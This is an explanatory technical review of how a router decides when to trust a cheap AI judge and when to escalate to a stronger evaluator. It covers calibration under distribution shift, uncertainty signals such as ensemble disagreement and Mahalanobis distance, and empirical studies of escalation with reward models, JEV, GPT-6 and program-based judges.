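Ordinary confidence also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises because people disagree about which of two similar answers is better, and more data would not remove it. The second arises because the training data contain too few similar cases. A reward model's score difference reflects only the first, so it can be large even for a type of answer missing from the training data. When Xu and colleagues measured the second separately, it was higher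 on two benchmarks than on their training data, and accuracy on the benchmarks fell as it rose.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), an early theoretical paper, showed that a classifier can become almost certain about inputs unlike any it was trained on. It studied networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. If someone keeps scaling up an input, it eventually stays within one region, where the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to its distance from the origin. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence. Five times as far out, the gap is about 5 and the confidence is 99.3%.

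Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Refusing to answer when confidence is low therefore doesn't catch these inputs. *Temperature scaling*, a common way to improve calibration by dividing all the scores by a constant, only means that the input has to be further away before confidence gets that high. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra class to the network prevents confidence from approaching 100% on distant inputs. The original theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, which isn't true of image pixels, and it doesn't cover the transformer networks behind most language-model judges, so the evidence for transformers has to come from experiments.

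*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large comparison. The study distorted test images in 16 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary test images, but its calibration error grew sharply as the distortions became more severe. An *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, worked best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

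### Confident errors in satellite images

More recent work shows that these remedies are not always enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder to recognise what a satellite or aerial image shows, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The classifiers are not AI judges, but a router that relied on their confidence would face the same problem.

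Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, and almost every model became overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues then counted the images where the distortion had moved the encoder's output by more than the median amount and the classifier gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. These made up 9.9% of test images on average. The full share of confident errors may be higher, because this count leaves out images whose encoder output moved less.

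A router that escalates only low-confidence answers would accept all of these errors. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on the rest, but this benefit shrank towards zero as the distortions grew worse. Low accuracy explains part of the decline. When only 15% of answers are right, removing 10% of them can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if every removed answer is wrong.

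The confidence ranking, however, got worse. Lehmann and colleagues also used a score that covers every possible escalation rate and equals zero for a perfect ranking. This score rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 under moderate cloud. At those average accuracies, a random ranking would score roughly 0.15 and 0.37. Confidence therefore still carried some information under moderate cloud, but much less than on clear images.

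Temperature scaling made almost no difference. For encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderate cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly and sometimes made calibration worse under heavy cloud. One possible reason is that Lehmann and colleagues trained five small classifiers on the same encoder, so all five received the same distorted information, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks separately. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

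The encoders may explain some of the overconfidence. Those trained on satellite or aerial images changed their output less in response to clouds or noise than those trained on everyday photographs, yet they lost just as much useful information. The classifier then stayed confident because the numbers it received looked almost normal. Confident errors on strongly displaced images were also more common with the satellite and aerial encoders (14%) than with the others (6%). This is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, was an exception because its output changed little but it was the least overconfident.

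Uncertainty can remain useful when the change is milder. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a model to trace blood vessels in retinal photographs and tested it on two other image collections. Its main accuracy score fell by 6.5 points, but its uncertainty still ranked errors well, with an AUROC above 0.83. Maganti measured uncertainty by how much the model's predictions differed when the same image was flipped or rotated, rather than by the confidence of a single prediction. Temperature scaling didn't improve the choice of which pixels to send to a person.

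### Accepting too much or escalating too much

A change in the judge's confidence can cause two opposite routing errors. The router can accept verdicts it should have escalated, or it can escalate too many inputs and lose the savings that justified using a cheap judge. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) call these errors overconfident acceptance and underconfident deferral in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*.

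Mitra and colleagues tested a small image classifier that passed an image to a larger one whenever its confidence was below 0.7. On ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, the combined system was right 92.2% of the time. Under mild noise, the larger model was still right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%, so passing images on could still improve accuracy considerably. But the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to which images to pass on. Its routing score fell from 0.69 to about 0.35, on a scale where 0 is random routing and 1 is ideal. The researchers estimate that the system lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy to poor routing, which the larger model could have recovered.

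When inputs changed gradually, the system became overconfident and accepted predictions it should have escalated. In sequences of 30 frames with slowly changing blur, noise or weather, accuracy fell to 80–85%, while the escalation rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. Predictions also changed less from one frame to the next, so a team that monitored only cost and stability would have seen both improve while accuracy declined.

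Better routing would not have solved the problem on the harder CIFAR-100 images. Under severe noise, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so the gain from escalating, a₂ − a₁, was close to zero. The larger model was not worth running, even though the small one was almost always wrong. A system in that position needs a different costly action, such as taking a new picture or asking a person.

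## Which signals show that the cheap judge should not be trusted?

A router has to estimate whether a verdict is wrong before anyone has checked it. It can use the judge's own confidence, the margin between its top two scores, disagreement among several judges, the input's distance from the training data, or a separate model that predicts errors. Only the last directly estimates the chance of an error. The others measure something related to that chance, and they fail when that measurement doesn't predict errors.

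### Confidence and margin

Confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. A classifier's confidence is the largest of its class probabilities. For a language model that answers "A" or "B", developers can read the probability the model assigns to each letter, or ask it to state a probability in words. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of answers. When the letter probabilities gave answer A more than an 80% chance of being better, they averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities in the same range averaged 88%, and A was better 76% of the time.

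For a router with a fixed budget, only the ranking of verdicts by confidence matters. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models, judges of the same kind as JEV. For JEV and a similar model from Perplexity, confidence separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.90. For a small 4-billion-parameter model, the range was 0.63 to 0.81.

The signal is weaker on some tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had JEV grade essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated. Its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six sets of graded ratings, and 0.49, no better than chance, on essays by English learners. Li and colleagues, whose cascade escalates JEV's least confident verdicts, found that this routing also worked less well on pairs designed to mislead by style.

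The *margin* is the top score minus the second-highest score. It ranks inputs in the same order as confidence when there are two options, but the rankings can differ when there are more. For example, if a judge assigns probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% to three verdicts on one input, and 50%, 25% and 25% on another, its confidence is 50% both times, but the margin is 5 points on the first and 25 on the second.

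When a reward model compares two answers, the margin is the score difference r₁ − r₂. This margin doesn't show how much evidence supports the scores. A difference of 2 gives 88% confidence whether the scores are accurate to within 0.1 or could each be off by 3.

### Disagreement among judges

One way to estimate how far off a score might be is to train several reward models and compare them. The models can differ in their random starting values or their training examples. If K models give an answer the scores r₁, …, r_K with mean r̄, their standard deviation is

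u = √( Σ(r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

Suppose five models score one answer 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and another answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The means are 5 and 3, and the standard deviations are 0.16 and 1.58. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives each answer an interval of r̄ ± βu, where r̄ is the mean score and u is the uncertainty, here the standard deviation. It counts a preference as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. With β = 2, the intervals are 4.7 to 5.3 and −0.2 to 6.2, which overlap, so a router using this rule would escalate the pair even though the margin of 2 between the means implies 88% confidence.

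Training several large models is expensive, so developers often train several small output layers on one shared network, or randomly switch off parts of a single network and measure how much its score changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that these methods generally picked out more reliable predictions than random selection, but performed inconsistently across three preference datasets. In *RewardUQ*, the size and starting point of the underlying model mattered most.

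Disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error that they all make. Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings and compared them with the verdicts of three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For Perplexity's model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A router that escalated only when the judges disagreed would have accepted almost all of JEV's most confident errors.

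Some of these errors may not be clear-cut. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. But the judges also made the same errors on items where all the raters agreed. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

### Distance from the training data

A router can also check how far an input is from the judge's training data, whatever the verdict. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

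D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where x is a list of numbers describing the input, μ is the average of those lists in the training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how they vary together.

Suppose the shop from the previous section describes each reply by its length and the number of products it mentions. The developers rescale both so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Longer replies usually mention more products, and the correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes

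D² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36.

A long reply that mentions many products, at (1.5, 1.5), has D² = 0.9/0.36 = 2.5, so D is about 1.6. A long reply that mentions few products, at (1.5, −1.5), has D² = 8.1/0.36 = 22.5, so D is about 4.7. Both are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, and neither has an unusual length or number of products. The second reply is unusual only because it is long and mentions few products. If the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 29% of replies have a D at least as large as the first reply's, but only about 1 in 77,000 have one at least as large as the second's.

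For a neural network, x is usually the list of numbers it computes just before its output. A classifier has one average per class, and the router uses the distance from x to the nearest average. A support gate compares a distance like this with a cutoff, while Xu and colleagues' reward model includes distance in its uncertainty estimate.

Mahalanobis distance can detect only differences that the network has learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal representations of them overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

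A network can also compute many numbers that are irrelevant to whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues used only the most helpful directions and raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average for four larger classifiers. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and directions that helped with one collection of images made detection worse on others. Training a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs has a similar problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that such a detector will probably do well on the kinds of input it was trained on and fail on others.

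Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss any errors the judge makes on familiar ones, and it would trigger unnecessary reviews of unfamiliar inputs that the judge gets right.

### A model that predicts errors

Developers can instead train a second model on labelled examples to predict the judge's errors, as Yu and colleagues did in the salmon study. Such a model could learn, for example, that the shop's judge is often wrong about Spanish replies even when its confidence is high.

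*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic et al., 2026) compares its router with a model of this kind, trained to predict how much an input's loss would fall if an expert answered instead of the cheap model. The model did about as well as the router, and sometimes better, while the definition of loss stayed the same. When the definition changed, the model's performance dropped, and it would have needed retraining.

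The predictor may also have few errors to learn from, as in the salmon study. Because it learns from past inputs, it can fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons as the judge.

### Lack of data and real ambiguity

Xu and colleagues separated two kinds of uncertainty, usually called *epistemic* and *aleatoric*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real ambiguity in the answer, such as when competent reviewers disagree about whether a reply is rude.

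Suppose p is the probability a judge gives that a reply is bad, and q is the share of competent reviewers who would call it bad. If a label is 1 for bad and 0 for good, the expected squared difference between p and a random reviewer's label is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term depends only on how divided the reviewers are, so even a perfect evaluator has it. Peale and colleagues call it the *irreducible loss*. The second term is the *reducible loss*, which a better evaluator can reduce by giving a probability closer to q.

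For example, a judge might say 50% for two replies. One is about a product missing from its training data, and every informed reviewer would call the reply bad. The other is sarcastic, and reviewers are evenly split. The judge's expected loss is 0.25 on both. A perfect evaluator would say 100% for the reply about the new product and reduce the loss to zero. For the sarcastic reply it would still say 50%, and the loss would stay at 0.25. (A reviewer with more information, such as the customer's earlier messages, might resolve some of the ambiguity.)

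Ordinary confidence doesn't distinguish an ambiguous input from one the judge lacks the knowledge to assess, so other methods are needed. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to output both a mean score and a variance for qualities such as helpfulness. They used the variance to estimate ambiguity, and the largest difference between any two of three such models to estimate lack of knowledge. They acknowledge that the two sources of uncertainty are usually hard to distinguish. Li, Lu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that even ensembles don't show whether an input is unfamiliar.

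Collecting several labels for each input gives more direct evidence. Suppose the judge gives each of 100 replies a 50% chance of being bad, and reviewers label half of them bad. With one label per reply, the developers can't tell whether reviewers are evenly split on every reply or whether 50 replies are clearly bad and 50 clearly good. With two independent labels per reply, the labels would match on about half of the replies if reviewers were evenly split, and on all of them if every reply were clear, which is the only one of the two cases where escalating would help.

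### Accepting, escalating or abstaining

Peale and colleagues use labels of this kind to build a router that can accept the cheap model's prediction, escalate to a better evaluator, or *abstain* by giving no answer and perhaps asking the user to clarify.

The router sorts labelled inputs into groups by the cheap model's predicted class and confidence. It estimates each group's average irreducible loss I and reducible loss R from the spread of labels in the group. If escalating carries a penalty α and abstaining a penalty β, the expected loss is I + R for accepting, I + α for escalating and β for abstaining, and the router takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Escalating is therefore better than accepting when R is greater than α. The table uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.20.

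| Type of reply | I | R | Accept | Escalate | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 | Accept |
| Clear but unfamiliar | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.20 | Escalate |
| Ambiguous | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Abstain |

A router that used only total uncertainty would treat the unfamiliar and ambiguous replies alike, since accepting either has an expected loss of 0.25. If it escalated both, it would waste reviews on the ambiguous ones, just as the confidence rule did on images with random labels.

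The losses enter only in the last step, so a team can change them without retraining anything. Peale and colleagues prove that the router's average loss is at most Bε higher than that of the best router that uses only the cheap model's output. Here B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the estimated spread of labels is from the true one. If losses are between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.02, the router's average loss is at most 0.02 higher than the best router's. The proof assumes that the better evaluator gives the true probabilities. A router that also used other features of the input might do better.

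On artificial data designed to contain both kinds of uncertainty, the router did much better than one based on total uncertainty. The results were weaker on three real datasets, one of images and two of sentence pairs that people had labelled as contradictory, neutral or implied. There, the router beat the one based on total uncertainty when the cheap model was badly calibrated, but calibrating the model removed most of this advantage. In these datasets, the groups with high irreducible loss also tended to have high total loss, so separating the two hardly changed which inputs to escalate.

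The option to abstain was still useful on one of the sentence datasets, where the three-way router generally had a lower cost than routers that could only accept or escalate, or only accept or abstain. But few teams have several labels per input. With only one label, the estimated irreducible loss would always be zero. With two, the simplest estimate for squared loss would average half the true value, so the router would escalate too many ambiguous inputs unless the team corrected for this.

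### The value of a query

In the salmon study, a miss and a false alarm had different costs, but each cost was fixed. In other tasks the harm from an error varies from one input to the next, so the router has to estimate it along with the chance of an error. The value of a *query*, meaning a request to the expensive evaluator, is

P(judge is wrong) × expected loss when it is wrong.

Suppose a judge picks the best of several answers. On a medical question, it has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one, and a wrong pick lowers quality by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a request for a joke, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, but the jokes are all similar, so a wrong pick lowers quality by only 0.04. The expected loss in quality is 0.05 on the medical question and 0.02 on the joke, so the router should check the medical question first, even though the judge is far more confident about it.

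Landesberg uses this formula for an expensive evaluator that always finds the best answer. Querying a fallible one would be worth less.

### The best-of-four study

Landesberg tested how well a language model could choose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the system picked the highest-scoring answer, breaking ties at random. The reference labels were quality scores between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

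The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, which many teams would find acceptable. But the judge captured only 21.0% of the quality gain that always picking the best answer would give over picking at random. It chose the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

The overall correlation was misleading because differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Suppose all four answers to an easy prompt have reference scores of about 0.9, and all four answers to a hard one have scores of about 0.3. A judge that gives every easy answer 90 and every hard answer 30 will correlate strongly with the reference scores, but it can't choose among the answers to either prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

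If quality and scores followed bell curves and there were no ties, the share of the gain captured would equal this within-prompt correlation, or 27%. The actual share was lower partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt.

Landesberg then simulated a router that could replace the judge's choice with the best answer on a limited share of prompts. One version escalated the prompts with the smallest margin between the top two scores, and another escalated prompts at random. The table shows the average quality of the selected answers.

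| Prompts escalated | Chosen at random | Smallest margin | Best possible choice of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.814 |
| 25% | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.834 |
| 50% | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

Landesberg explains this with the two factors in the value of a query. The judge was right slightly more often when the margin was larger (correlation 0.06), but when it was wrong, a larger margin went with a slightly larger loss (correlation 0.03). The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the margin had almost no relation to the value of a query.

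These correlations are tiny, and coarse scores could more simply explain most of the failure, even if the judge can detect some doubtful choices. In a subsample of 500 prompts, the top two scores were tied on 99%, so a router that picks a quarter of the prompts is choosing almost at random.

Other signals did better on the same 500 prompts. Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% interval around each score and escalated the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals. This captured 26% of the possible improvement over random escalation, compared with 5% for the margin. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but prompts with wide intervals were still slightly more likely to have a wrong choice, and their wrong choices were worse.

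Scoring each answer five times and measuring the variation worked about as well. When Landesberg sorted the prompts into five groups by this variation, the groups with more variation tended to have fewer errors, but each error was much more serious. A designer who tested only how well this signal predicted errors might have rejected it.

### How far the result generalises

Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts. All five showed the gap between overall and within-prompt correlation, but its effect varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B captured 18.6% of the possible gain and GPT-5.2 captured 69.4%, so the main study's 21% is not typical of all language-model judges.

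The scoring format also matters. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a smaller test with four answers per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the gain by comparing every pair and 26.2% by scoring each answer separately.

The evidence against routing by margin is narrower because it comes from one judge with coarse scores, so confidence may still be useful for a judge with finer probabilities. If a judge gives a right-or-wrong verdict and all errors are equally serious, the second factor in the formula is constant, and a router with a reliable expensive evaluator only needs to rank inputs by their chance of error. In Subramanian's study, the stronger models' confidence ranked inputs this way fairly well.

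The better signals may also be weaker on other kinds of data. On a set of mathematics problems with answers graded only as correct or incorrect, the correlation between interval width and the value of a query was 0.13, half the 0.26 in the main data.

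## Does escalating uncertain cases work in practice?

A router that escalates uncertain cases should do better than always taking the costly action, and better than taking it on the same number of inputs chosen at random. If it is no more accurate than random escalation, its uncertainty signal is useless, however good the strong judge is. Researchers have made both comparisons in experiments with language models, and have tested a similar arrangement on patients in a large medical trial.

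### Escalation during training

Xu and colleagues wanted to use a strong judge in a training run without running it on every pair of answers. Their cheap judge is a *pairwise* reward model, which reads a prompt and two answers together and estimates the difference in quality. Most reward models score each answer separately, which makes their uncertainty hard to measure. Adding 3 to every score for one prompt changes no preference, so two models can rank the answers identically but give very different scores, and the gap would look like uncertainty. A score difference avoids this because the constant cancels out.

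The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, and trained it on 6,766 labelled pairs, showing each pair in both orders. To measure how far a new pair is from this data, they used a method called SNGP. The network turns the pair into a list of numbers, and a fixed random transformation turns that into another list, φ. A weighted sum of φ gives the score difference, g. After training, one more pass through the data produces a matrix Σ, which is large in directions where the training data contain few examples. The uncertainty is

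u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ),

where the constant λ sets the scale. A pair that resembles many training pairs has a u close to 1, and an unusual pair has a higher one. The model's final estimate is g/u, so it is also less confident about unusual pairs. If g is 2, the model gives the first answer an 88% chance of being better when u is 1, but 81% when u is 1.4.

The router escalates a case when its epistemic uncertainty, u, is above a threshold, regardless of g, because a stronger judge may be able to reduce that uncertainty.

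DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two answers and picks one or declares a tie. To combine its verdicts with the reward model's estimates, Xu and colleagues assign each verdict a probability (close to 1 for a win, close to 0 for a loss and exactly ½ for a tie) and convert it into a score difference. For example, a win assigned a probability of 99% becomes a difference of 4.6.

The training algorithm generates several answers to each prompt, rates each one by its average score difference from the others, and makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Suppose the reward model scores answer A 0.5 above B and 0.2 below C, and DeepSeek-R1, the strong judge, prefers A to D, which counts as a difference of 4.6. A's rating is then (0.5 − 0.2 + 4.6)/3, or about 1.6. The strong judge's verdict far outweighs the other two comparisons, so this design depends on that judge being reliable.

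The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench when the router escalated the most uncertain pairs and when it escalated the same number of pairs at random.

| Pairs escalated | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

With 44.1% of the calls, the router achieved 69% of the improvement that the strong judge could provide, compared with 45% for random escalation. On the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.3%. The strong judge alone got 78.9%, so the router still accepted many wrong verdicts there. On RewardBench, a broader and easier test, escalating 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for random escalation and 92.3% for the strong judge alone.

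The effect on trained models was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama on about 20,000 prompts with four answers to each, then tested it on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge assesses answers to open-ended prompts. The win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Escalating the uncertain comparisons, 18.3% of the total, raised it to 29.8%, while escalating a similar number at random gave 28.5%.

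These differences may be mostly noise. When the researchers escalated 6.4% of comparisons at random, the win rate fell to 26.5%, 1.6 points lower than with no strong judge. That drop is about as large as the best gain from routing. They also didn't train a model with DeepSeek-R1 judging every comparison, so it isn't clear how much a perfect router could have raised the win rate.

### JEV backed by GPT-6

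Li and colleagues ran the main recent test of escalation between AI judges. They compared JEV with 16 other judges on 5,172 judgments, including choosing the better of two answers and checking an answer against evidence. The language models had to return only a verdict and probabilities, as JEV does.

JEV and GPT-6 both scored 92.5% on RewardBench. On HaluEval, where the judge checks short answers against supplied evidence, JEV scored 87.3% and GPT-6 88.4%. But on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%. The gap was largest on logic puzzles, where JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 95.9%. JEV did worse when it had to work something out than when it could judge from the text alone.

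JEV judges each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the router averages the probabilities. Suppose JEV gives answer A a 97% chance of being better when A comes first, and 79% when it comes second. The average, 88%, is below the 90% threshold, so the router sends the pair to GPT-6, which judges it without access to JEV's verdict. Li and colleagues chose this threshold using 96 labelled pairs, then kept it fixed for the 1,610 pairs in the table.

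| Pairs | JEV alone | Router | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee, relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Over all the pairs, the router was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7 points. A router can beat its strong judge if its two judges make different errors. On the full set of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, JEV was right on 60 that GPT-6 got wrong, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that JEV got wrong. Using JEV's verdict when JEV is confident and GPT-6's otherwise can avoid some of each judge's errors.

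However, the router's advantage over GPT-6 came entirely from RewardBench, and some of it may be due to wrong labels. A member of the research team examined disputed items from a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. On the 29 pairs where JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, they sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5, and had no clear preference on the other 7. The evidence that the router was more accurate than GPT-6 is therefore weaker than the evidence that it roughly preserved GPT-6's accuracy at less than half the fee.

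The saving looks large partly because GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much and was 1.1 points more accurate on the 4,850 public judgments. When GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-6 as the strong judge, the router scored 91.2%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 alone. It cost 17% of GPT-6's fee, but about a third of GPT-5.6's own. (The researchers chose the threshold for this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the main test.)

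The router also beat random escalation. With GPT-6 as the strong judge, it scored 90.2% on the same 4,850 judgments, compared with 89.0% for escalating randomly chosen items at the same cost.

JEV's low price was only part of the reason, because a very cheap judge saves little unless its confidence shows which verdicts to accept. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1 mini as the cheap judge, which costs about a thirtieth as much as GPT-6. Its confidence was so uninformative that the router accepted only 8.1% of its JudgeBench verdicts and saved less than 2% of the fee. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, the router accepted 63.3% of verdicts but was 7.4 points less accurate than GPT-6.

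### The live test

Li and colleagues calculated these results from stored outputs. They then ran the router live on 570 pairs from two new collections, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. They fixed the procedure before calling any model and set each collection's threshold using 100 other labelled pairs from it. They used a more cautious rule for choosing thresholds than before, which gave thresholds of 95% and 99%.

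JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs. GPT-6 and the router both scored 90.2%, with a 95% interval of ±0.7 points for the difference. The router escalated 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and cost 75.5% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair, or $12.50 instead of $16.60 per 1,000 pairs. It escalated 93% of the pairs JEV got wrong, but JEV had been right on about 70% of the pairs it escalated. A threshold of 90% would have cut the cost to 62% of GPT-6's and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

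The router's median response took 1.87 seconds, barely faster than the 1.91 for GPT-6 alone, because an escalated pair has to wait for both judges. When Li and colleagues ran the router live on 510 pairs from the earlier benchmarks, it accepted just over half of JEV's verdicts and the median fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27. The slowest responses were still nearly as slow as GPT-6's.

These results are consistent with the theory of escalation. A router can save money only on inputs that the cheap judge handles well, so the savings from the same pair of judges varied, from 73% of the fee on RewardBench to 33% on JudgeBench and 25% in the live test.

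### Where JEV's confidence failed

Like reward models, JEV can be swayed by an answer's style. On RM-Bench, its accuracy was 85.4% when both answers had the same style, but 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The AUROC of JEV's confidence also fell, from 0.84 to 0.76. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the correct answer was.

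A router with a threshold of 90% would score 89.1% on these misleading pairs, one point below GPT-6. Raising the threshold to 99% would close the gap, but the router would then escalate 76% of pairs. A team would therefore lose either some accuracy or most of the savings because of the shortcut, and it wouldn't know which threshold it needed unless it had tested for the shortcut.

JEV's confidence was also a weak signal on pairs that test whether an answer follows explicit formatting instructions. Its AUROC on these pairs was 0.57 in the live test, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 on the other subjects in the same collection.

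Escalation failed on general prose without a reference text, where JEV was confident but barely better than chance. On 200 such responses, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.498. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge tested there, agreed with the human labels only 56.0% of the time, despite an average confidence of 0.96. Both judges were more accurate when checking summaries against their source documents, but a router would gain little there because their accuracy was about equal (69.8% for JEV and 69.3% for GPT-5.4).

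Rao and Callison-Burch found that a router starting with JEV saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge. Their other judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Such a router can still be worthwhile for cutting costs, but it offers little to a team that needs better verdicts.

### Judges written as programs

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) replace the cheap judge with Python functions that score answers by fixed criteria. One function, for example, measures logical coherence by checking how much the vocabulary changes between parts of an answer, and deducts points for contradictions or text that breaks off. Their system, PAJAMA, uses a language model only to write the functions, which then run locally without any fee per judgment.

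The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs based on ten sets of criteria. Each program scores both answers in a pair and votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are too close. The researchers tested the programs on 500 labelled pairs from each dataset, discarded those that did worse than chance, and kept the best of the rest, which left fewer than twenty. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others and combines the votes into a probability that the first answer is better. PAJAMA escalates a pair to a language model if every program abstains or the probability is close to 50%.

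Across five sets of preference data, PAJAMA's programs alone were right 78.1% of the time. They were about as accurate as OLMo 2 13B, a mid-sized open model, and 47 times faster. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 85.7%. Escalating uncertain pairs to OLMo 3 7B raised PAJAMA's accuracy to 82.2%, at about twice the speed of using OLMo 3 7B for every pair. In tests with three sizes of OLMo 2, escalating by the combined probability worked better than escalating pairs at random or escalating those with the longest prompts or answers.

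With most of the small language models, accuracy was highest when PAJAMA escalated between 32% and 42% of pairs. Escalating more lowered accuracy, which can happen when the second evaluator also makes mistakes. PAJAMA combined with OLMo 2 7B was 5 points more accurate than OLMo 2 7B alone. But Huang and colleagues found the best escalation rates by trying many thresholds on the test data, so a team that had to choose a threshold in advance might gain less.

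The programs rely heavily on surface features. When the researchers added formatting to one of two answers of similar quality, the programs' combined verdict changed in 23% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the nine language models compared. If most of the programs favor formatted answers, they will agree on a well-formatted wrong answer and the router will accept it.

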